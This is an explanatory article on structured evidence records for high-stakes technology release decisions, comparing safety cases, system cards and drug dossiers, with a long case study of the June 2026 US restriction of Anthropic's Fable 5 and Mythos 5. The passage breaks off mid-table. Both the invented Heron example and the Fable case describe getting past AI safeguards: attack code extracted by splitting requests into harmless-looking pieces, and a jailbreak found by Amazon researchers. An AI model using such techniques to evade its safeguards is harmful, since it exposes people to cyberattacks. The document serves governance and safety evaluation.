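# Structured evidence records for high-consequence technology release decisions

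## What a structured evidence record is

A structured evidence record, or evidence record for short, is a document or database that links each claim relevant to a decision to its sources, its status and its counter-evidence. It is used for release decisions, which are choices to launch, restrict, delay or withdraw a technology, such as a medicine, an industrial plant or a powerful AI model. Developers, regulators and outside analysts keep these records so that people who took no part in a decision can check what it was based on.

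No standard defines the term, and such records have many names. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, includes an "evidence-to-decision record". *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case" for AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. This file links one claim to its evidence, its assumptions and the uses it can justify. The open-source foundation Eclipse, in its Trustable Software Framework for critical software, asks developers to issue a "Trustable Report" with each release.

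Official standards cover only part of this. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, provides templates for describing datasets and models. NIST leaves whole AI systems to future work because it judges practice there less mature, and it asks readers whether "documentation artifact" is the right name for what it is standardizing. People also disagree about how long to keep the files. In comments collected in *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, a law firm suggests three years after a system goes out of use, and a group of music-industry associations wants at least seven.

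### The parts of a record

A structured evidence record has a decision question at the top and claims listed under it. The decision question is one sentence that names the options and who will choose between them. A claim is one statement that the decision partly depends on and that a reader can check, so "The model is safe" is too broad.

Every claim needs a source trail, the path back to the first document, test or witness that supports it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence, including results of testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), comparisons with benchmarks, structured expert judgment, data from real-world operation, and mechanistic evidence, which explains why a model behaves as it does. Counter-evidence goes in the same entry as the supporting evidence, with its own source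 trail.

A status label then marks how well supported the claim is, for example established, contested or unverified. Srivastava uses four labels: supported, refuted, unresolved and not applicable. The "supported" label applies only to the versions, conditions and period that the evidence covers, and "unresolved is not synonymous with safe".

The next part of the record contains the findings of independent reviewers, the people or bodies that check the record and whose pay, appointment and right to publish do not depend on the result. Evidence that contains trade secrets or would help an attacker goes into a restricted annex that only cleared reviewers may see. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) recommends that the public part still name the kind of information missing, the reason, and who can inspect it. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a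 missing test was withheld or never run.

The last part is the decision note, a signed statement of the decision, the claims it rests on, and any conditions or dissent. It is kept separate from the evidence because, as Srivastava explains, a passing test does not by itself change a claim's status, and that status does not by itself authorize a release. A person must make both decisions and be accountable for them.

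### One entry, field by field

Suppose that an invented developer, Northgate, wants to release an invented AI model, Heron 1.0. One entry in the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision question | Should Northgate release Heron 1.0 to the general public, to vetted customers only, or not yet? |
| Claim 7 | With the release safeguards on, fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get working attack code out of Heron 1.0 succeed. |
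| Supporting source | Northgate's internal test of 4 April: no successes in 300 attempts. Full log in the restricted annex. |
| Counter-evidence | A security firm's test of 20 April on the same version: 2 successes in 50 attempts. The firm split each request into harmless-looking pieces. |
| Reviewer's finding | An independent reviewer reran both tests and got similar results. None of Northgate's 300 attempts used split requests. |
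| Status label | Contested |
| What would settle it | An outside team makes at least 299 attempts with split requests, and none succeeds. |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or on any change to the model or its safeguards |
| Decision note | Northgate's safety director does not rely on claim 7 and limits the release to vetted customers until the retest. The product director dissents: split requests are too rare to matter. |

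The entry puts Northgate's result and the security firm's under one claim and one model version, which narrows the disagreement to whether the tests should include split requests. A folder of documents could hold every fact in this table, but the facts would be spread across Northgate's published report, the security firm's blog post, and the reviewer's letter. Readers would be reassured if they read only the report and alarmed if they read only the blog post.

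If n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate lies below 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) at confidence level c. Srivastava calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to put the rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, so Northgate's 300 meet that threshold. But the formula assumes that the trials resemble what the system will meet in use. The security firm's two successes are a reason to doubt this, and a reader who saw only the figure "0 of 300" would not know about them.

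The expiry field guards against relying on evidence after the system it describes has changed. *R-BED* illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A small change to the agent's instructions leaves all the evidence valid, but a major change of model voids the test showing that the agent cannot overpay, and the claim based on that test becomes unresolved again. Srivastava has not tried the scheme on real decisions and warns that a record can satisfy all the scheme's rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

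### The family of documents

Several established kinds of document serve part of this purpose. They differ most in who writes them and in whether the writer is trying to persuade.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | Does the writer argue for a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The operator or developer | A regulator, or the company's own approvers | Yes: the system is safe enough for a stated use |
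| Drug-approval dossier | The drug company | A medicines regulator | Yes: the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use |
| System card | The AI developer | Customers, researchers, the public | Partly: it reports tests and limits, but accompanies a release the developer has chosen to make |
| Risk report | The AI developer | Its leadership, outside reviewers, often the public | Usually: the risk stands at a stated level |
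| Neutral claim-by-claim record | Someone without a stake in the outcome | All sides of a dispute | No |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument is as necessary as the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written from the safety engineering tradition, criticizes one outline of an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without the reasoning that should connect them. Engineers often draw that reasoning as a diagram, in which a top claim branches into smaller ones until each can be supported directly by evidence. They also expect the case to follow a system from early design until its retirement. AI developers do not yet meet this standard, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September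 2026) describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star".

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards, issued with a release. Even a long one is usually the developer's own account. Developers use the label loosely. Anthropic uses it for reports on a model's capabilities, its safety evaluations and the decision to deploy it. The AI Research Center points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described a product made of several models and a router that chose between them, while the main evaluations covered particular models inside it. A reader therefore has to check whether a result belongs to the model or to the product people use.

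In a risk report, a developer assesses the risks its models pose and the measures against them. One report can cover several models, including models used only inside the company, which a card tied to a single release would miss. The drug-approval dossier is the most demanding of the company-written documents, because the regulator's staff can redo the analysis from the underlying trial data instead of relying on the summary.

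### Arguing a case and laying out a dispute

Whoever writes a safety case starts from a conclusion and assembles the claims that would justify it. It makes sense to let the interested party do this. Wilkinson (2002), then an official in Australia's offshore safety section, argues in *Safety Cases* that whoever creates a risk must manage it, and that only the operator knows the installation well enough to analyse what could go wrong. The regulator's role is to challenge the analysis, and the operator's written reasoning gives it something specific to challenge.

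The arrangement fails when nobody challenges the document, which then serves only to approve a decision already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks writing safety cases makes developers reason worse, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start of development, and that the problem is AI safety cases that developers write at the end to justify deployment. This seems right as a description of good practice, but an outsider may have no easy way to tell from a finished document which kind it is.

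One proposed remedy is to pair the safety case with a "risk case", an opposing argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That history is evidence against replacing safety cases with risk cases, but weaker evidence against using the two together.

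The compiler of a neutral record instead starts from the disputed statements and lists the evidence each side can offer on each one. The Heron entry is an example, since Northgate and the security firm could both accept it as accurate while disagreeing about the release. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a record organized claim by claim in this way. The drawback of a neutral record is that it contains no argument about what the claims imply when taken together. A minister or chief executive with forty entries, a dozen of them contested, still has to decide which ones matter, whereas a safety case at least includes a proposed answer.

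One document can also combine the two approaches. Under the Eclipse framework, the developer writes a structured argument for each software release and attaches confidence scores to it. The resulting label means only that users have enough information to decide for themselves whether the software deserves trust.

### Where these records come from

Sources disagree about when safety cases began. Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Cullen, the Scottish judge who had led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, treats that year's nuclear law as a licensing scheme in his 1996 lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*. He finds the model for safety cases in chemical-plant rules of 1984. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because a standard condition of the nuclear licence requires the operator to maintain an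 adequate safety case, as Wilkinson explains. The chemical rules followed an explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough in England in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy two years later. Cullen contrasts them with an older style of lawmaking that prescribed one remedy for one cause. For example, after a broken beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated, an 1864 law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Major accidents tend to come from several factors coinciding and seldom repeat themselves exactly, so the 1984 rules required manufacturers to identify the hazards of their own plants and show that they had controls in place.

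The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. The first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The rules that followed were stricter than those for chemical plants, where the regulator could demand improvements but did not formally approve safety cases. After 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an offshore installation without a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 1995, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*). An operator that departed from the procedures in its own case risked prosecution. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit came from writing the case. While preparing its case, one operator found long stretches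 of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

Medicine developed its dossiers separately, but also in response to disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States, Congress also required companies to prove effectiveness with well-controlled studies. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan later agreed on a common format for the dossier, which has no equivalent in AI development. Its five modules hold regional paperwork, summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical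 studies, so any assessor knows where to find the study behind a statement in the summary.

### What makes a release decision high-consequence

Few product launches warrant this much work. Srivastava counts a consequence as high if the harm would be severe or irreversible, and judges this before considering safeguards. A strong safeguard lowers the remaining risk but does not move the decision into a lower class. Without this rule, a developer could avoid strict review by citing the safeguards that the review should test.

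Reversibility depends on the form of a release as well as on the technology. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off, although this disrupts customers who rely on it. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, so withdrawing them has little effect.

The third condition is that one party holds most of the evidence. Wilkinson remarks that the operator of an installation will always know it better than any regulator. Similarly, an AI developer has the training data, the internal tests and the incident logs. Outsiders who cannot repeat the tests have to rely on a traceable account of them. The better-informed party can also be a government acting on intelligence it will not publish. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the two sides had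 no shared record.

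## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026, a decision made without a shared record

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting who could use its two newest AI models. Within five hours, the company had switched both off for every customer worldwide. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe the restriction as the first explicit US government limit on the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. The public version was back on 1 July. In the meantime, the government, Anthropic, Amazon and one outside expert each held a different part of the evidence.

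Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying system that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on the claim that its safeguards kept users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

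### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours beforehand. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. The company also said it expected narrower jailbreaks.

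Whether the government approved the release is less clear. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had given several notices of the launch and that the government did not object. Two days later, a person close to the company told Reuters (Freifeld, 2026) that the government had approved it, and *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's position as "explicit approval". The first account describes only a lack of objection, and none of the three cites a document.

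Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, tested Fable 5, found a way past some of its safeguards and wrote a report. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but Herrera and Nolan report that he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. Amazon shared its report with officials that night. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but Axios neither names them nor describes their evidence.

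The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

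Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to his letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The demand covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick did not explicitly order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

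Lutnick did give a reason. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or obtain them, as Freifeld reported from a copy of the letter. But he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter was an "is informed" notice, a tool for telling one company confidentially that it now needs a licence, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. On the night of the shutdown, the evidence was distributed like this:

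| Evidence | Government | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report | Had it from 11 June | Had a report it believed to be this one | Anthropic's description only |
| Warnings from at least five other companies | Received them on 11 and 12 June | No published account shows that it saw them | Nothing until the next day's press reports |
| The government's reasons | Had them | Had a verbal account and a letter without specifics | Anthropic's description only |
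| Tests of the safeguards before release | Took part in some | Had its own results and worked with outside testers | Anthropic's summary only |

### When the written report reached Anthropic

Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of a jailbreak. In the same statement, it said it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and had checked the abilities described there against other models. Anthropic therefore had a written report by that evening at the latest, but had not received it from the government.

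Amazon is the likely source of the report. According to Herrera and Nolan, it notified Anthropic promptly and before Jassy's call. They say the researchers were testing the newly released model, which would mean Anthropic received the report between 9 and 12 June. Nobody has published the day or hour. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

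Anthropic asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Anthropic had recently shared it with her and that nobody expected an export control to follow, which suggests that she received it before the order. Axios, however, places her involvement after the models were shut down.

When Anthropic received the report affects both sides' accounts. If Anthropic had it a day or two before the 1 p.m. call, the company had more warning of the problem than the 90-minute deadline suggests, though still no warning of an export control. If the report arrived on Friday afternoon, the company judged the finding to be minor after only a few hours' work. A smaller uncertainty is whether Anthropic received the same document the government relied on. Anthropic inferred that it had, but no public statement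 from Amazon or the government confirms this.

### The administration's account

Officials, most of them anonymous, described a serious security risk and said Anthropic would not deal with it. Sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first response was "no, we're not going to do anything". Another official, quoted by Politico and again in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's reaction to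 the warning.

The administration also answered the objection that other models could do similar things. An official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger lies in the capabilities that the safeguards restrict, so even a small flaw in the safeguards is alarming, even if the first people to exploit it found little.

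Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it first threatened export controls over this kind of access, but a source close to Anthropic says the company cut the firm off when asked, without any such threat. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the order rested partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos.

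An official with a credible report and no time to test it might reasonably ask for a pause. Anthropic had itself called the underlying abilities too dangerous for general release. It could turn a hosted model back on later, but nobody could undo an attack carried out in the meantime.

The case explains the restriction on Fable 5 better than the restriction on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and its vetted users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. The suspected Chinese access would explain why Lutnick's letter covered both models, but that suspicion rests only on anonymous sources, and officials have not said publicly how much it influenced the decision.

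### Anthropic's account

Anthropic publicly described the finding as narrow, said that other public models could produce the same results, and objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It had been given very little time and no specific account of the danger. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

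Anthropic's description of the finding changed between its two June posts. The 12 June post described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could do the same, so the addition may not change the risk. Still, anyone who relied on the first post had an incomplete account of the finding, and could not have noticed the omission without the report.

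Moussouris supported Anthropic. She believes she is the only outside expert to have read the report, and she judged that it described ordinary defensive work that should never have triggered an export control. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and helped write international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and her post offers her reading of it without any tests of her own. Axios reported that administration officials objected to her for a different reason, seeing her as a "radical Democrat".

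More than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter against the controls by 14 June, and the number soon reached about 100. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is good evidence of what the profession thought about restricting such models, but little evidence of what Amazon found.

### Restoration, 26 June to 1 July

Talks began at once. On Saturday 13 June, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's technical staff then went to Washington, but by Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. According to press accounts cited in Herrera and Nolan's report, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts consider such safeguards impossible at present.

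Lutnick first eased the block on 26 June, when he allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of named organizations. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that his letter cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He had also determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that it extended to their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

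On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but access to Mythos 5 was not fully restored. It remained limited to the approved US organizations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

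The only change outsiders could identify was that Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (CyberScoop reports 99.9%) but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had written that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The classifier's reported success suggests that she was too pessimistic about a fix, though the extra false alarms partly support her second point. The administration's position also gets some support, since a repair was possible, although it took Anthropic and the government more than two weeks, not 90 minutes.

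The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, also became involved because of the classifier. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is paraphrasing a government finding and gives no dates, methods or results. If this is accurate, it raises an awkward question about Lutnick's decision, because the old safeguards were in place when he acted. It would not prove him wrong, because even with good safeguards there can be a real risk that a hostile government will get hold of a model by another route.

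The published terms of the settlement come in two versions. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic would tell the government about malicious use, search for security risks and deal with them, and contribute to standards for later models. In its own, longer list, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards and staff to help with testing. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard, including a common scale for jailbreak severity.

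The lists overlap, but neither shows which promises were conditions of the models' return and which were offered voluntarily. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the department often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's public journal, but negotiated this agreement privately. The next company to face such an order can therefore learn little from the agreement.

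### Congress asks for the evidence

A bipartisan group of four House members had written to Lutnick on 18 June, while the models were still offline. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They wanted the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations and the names of those who prepared them. They also asked when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what would lead the department to lift it. Because some of the evidence might be secret, they offered to hear it in a classified meeting.

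Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest public answers on 14 July, when he testified at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July that he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He explained that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

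Kessler's description of licensing practice answers only part of what the House members had asked. They had cited a provision of the 2018 export control law that requires interagency consultation and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. Lutnick had relied on a neighbouring provision, which allows interim controls on such technology. Kessler's description does not settle whether the second provision lets the department skip the steps required by the first. It is also disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model itself. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed on 23 June argue that the department's likely position does not easily follow from the law.

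When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the evidence, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau, which was responsible for the control, had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department handles assessments, and named CAISI. The best-known public account of CAISI's view comes from the company under restriction. In the reported exchange, Kessler did not say whether CAISI had assessed the Amazon finding before 12 June.

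Other members were more concerned about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler said the president's executive order of 2 June was the current framework, and companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not follow it. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler told him that more regulation did not mean more national security. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also presented the controls as a step towards objective standards across government.

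### What the public and Congress could not establish

The letters, posts, testimony and press reports still left these questions open after the hearing. Documents that probably exist would largely answer most of them.

| Open question | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the government approve Fable 5's release, or only raise no objection? | The messages between Anthropic and officials before 9 June |
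| What did Amazon find, and did the government and Anthropic receive the same report? | The report, with its versions and delivery times, in a restricted annex if necessary |
| What did the other companies tell officials? | Dated notes of their calls |
| Did anyone in government test Amazon's finding before the order? | CAISI's assessment, with its date and the model version tested |
| Did suspected Chinese access to Mythos contribute to the decision? | A statement of the grounds for each model separately, with the intelligence in a classified annex |
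| Did Anthropic refuse to act on 12 June, and how long did it have? | Both sides' notes of that day's calls |
| Would the same finding about another company's model lead to the same order? | The threshold that officials applied, and their results for comparable models |
| Which change made the risk acceptable by 30 June: the new classifier, Anthropic's promises, or a second look at the original evidence? | The evaluation that Lutnick cited when he withdrew the controls |
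| What happens if Anthropic breaks one of its commitments? | The full text of the agreement |

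## Stating the decision and breaking it into claims

In June 2026 the government and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked whether a narrow finding justified a recall. Officials also wanted to know whether they could trust the company to act on a warning, which no test of Fable 5 could show. An evidence record therefore begins by stating the decision in writing, before listing the claims relevant to it.

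### Writing down the decision

Srivastava treats a decision as an authorization that a named authority gives for a limited period and with conditions. He wants the harm described just as closely: its kind, who would suffer it, how severe and widespread it would be, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The statement also needs the options, the deadline, a baseline for comparison and the findings that would change the choice. If Commerce Department officials had written one on 12 June, it might have looked like this:

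| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the department restrict Fable 5, Mythos 5 or both, and for which users? |
| Options | Leave both models online; keep Fable 5 online but block the kind of request Amazon used; suspend Fable 5 until Anthropic repairs it; require licences for particular countries or users; require a licence for every foreign person |
| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary |
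| Deadline | A stated hour, with the reason it cannot be later |
| Harm | A hostile intelligence service uses the models to break into US computer systems |
| Baseline | What the same service can already do with other models |
| Findings that would change the choice | Other available models do the same work equally well; an outside team confirms that a repair holds |

Some of these entries would have been hard to fill in. Lutnick signed the letter, but the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that President Trump approved the restriction. The 90-minute deadline is also unexplained. An attack already under way might justify it, but if nobody has exploited the weakness yet, there is time for a test.

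The deepest disagreement was over the baseline. Srivastava measures harm as what a release adds to what would have happened anyway, and Anthropic reasoned the same way when it compared Fable 5's output with that of other models. On that baseline, a flaw in the safeguards matters only if it lets users get something they couldn't already get elsewhere. Officials instead judged models by their underlying ability, and one told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* is closer to the officials' position. It argues that if users could easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose risks as large as those that prompt governments to intervene in other technologies. That argument depends on what a jailbreak gives access to, which a record would list as a separate claim.

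It also helps to agree on what happens when a claim fails. Mukundan and colleagues list four options for AI systems that judge people: narrowing the permitted use, requiring more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reviewing decisions already made. All four would suit a model release, and they make it harder for a developer to respond to every bad result by running another test.

### Setting thresholds before seeing results

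A threshold is the result at which the decision changes. People who already know the result can choose a threshold that gives the answer they want, often without noticing. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If its developer runs five independent tests and decides afterwards which one counts, the chance of having at least one pass to choose from is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). Medical researchers guard against this by naming a trial's main outcome before the trial begins.

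Choosing the pass mark late has a similar effect. In the invented Heron case, the limit was 1 success in 100 attempts, and the security firm got 2 in 50, or 4%. A product director who had seen that figure could propose a limit of 5% and give a plausible reason. Readers can detect this only if the record includes the original limit and the reason for it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) find that when developers report that outside testers found no dangerous capability, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold.

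Governments need the same discipline. An official who decides, after reading about one bypass, that no bypass is acceptable could restrict any model on the market, because every current safeguard can be bypassed somehow. When new information about the harm justifies a different threshold, the record should keep both versions, with dates and reasons, and show how the evidence compares with each.

### From a question to a tree of claims

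Srivastava requires a claim to set an observable boundary. His example is the claim that a check on the server rejects refunds over the limit, whatever the model writes. Anyone can test this by submitting a refund over the limit and seeing whether the server rejects it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a frontier AI safety claim as a published assertion about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about measures against its risks to society, that is likely to inform public governance, standards or purchasing. They separate descriptive statements, such as a benchmark score, from normative judgments that a model is safe enough or its safeguards are adequate. A score falls under the definition once a paper uses it to argue that a model should be deployed, that a safeguard is adequate, or that a model is above or below a danger threshold. By this rule, Anthropic's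 figure of over 99% for its new classifier is descriptive on its own, but its statement that Fable 5's risks are "comparable to the risks of existing models" is normative and needs evidence about those other models too.

The definition covers models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations, the thresholds in European and Californian law, and smaller models whose developers report tests for abilities such as autonomous hacking. For each claim, authors would list its scope, the materials needed to check it, how much they can disclose and what remains uncertain. The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so it leaves out much of what a release decision depends on. For example, a claim about whether a milder restriction would have worked concerns policy as well as a model.

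Safety engineers have two common ways of laying out claims. Claims-argument-evidence, which the London consultancy Adelard developed, uses the three elements in its name: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why that evidence is good enough. Goal structuring notation, from the University of York, calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". It adds "strategies", which explain how a large goal divides into smaller ones, and separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Part of a tree for Heron 1.0 might read:

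- Goal: Heron 1.0 is safe enough for general release.
  - Context: version 1.0 with its release safeguards on; "safe enough" means that it gives attackers little they cannot get elsewhere.
  - Strategy: examine each defence an attacker would have to get past.
    - Goal: fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get working attack code succeed, including attempts with split requests.
      - Solution: none until the retest.
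    - Goal: Northgate closes any account that keeps seeking attack code within an hour.
      - Solution: results of unannounced drills.
      - Assumption: people whose accounts it closes cannot easily open new ones.

The tree makes the missing retest obvious. In claims-argument-evidence, Northgate would also have to explain why drills predict its response to real attackers, perhaps because the same staff and software handle both. But even a tidy tree can omit a whole branch, as this one omits theft of the model's weights, which would let an attacker avoid both defences.

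Srivastava offers one way to look for gaps. For a harm that follows from a technical failure, he writes the expected loss as P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F, H], the product of the probability of the failure, the probability that it leads to harm despite the other controls, and the average severity of that harm. Each term needs its own evidence, and proof that a bypass works is evidence only for the first. He also warns that harm can occur without any failure, for example when an attacker uses debugging help that the model is supposed to give.

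In a neutral record, each main claim also needs a counter-claim, worded in a way its own supporters would accept, and an entry for what would refute the main claim. The refutation entry should be something a tester could observe or a document someone could produce. If the main claim's supporters cannot think of either, they need to narrow the claim before anyone collects evidence for it.

### The Fable 5 dispute as six claims

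The case for the shutdown rested largely on the first four claims below. The last two concern whether officials could have done less.

| Claim | Counter-claim | What would refute the claim | Public evidence by early July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding reproduces: Amazon's method gets Fable 5 to do work that its safeguards normally block | Fable 5 only did ordinary repair work | Another team repeats the method on the 9 June version and gets refusals | Yes: Anthropic accepts the finding |
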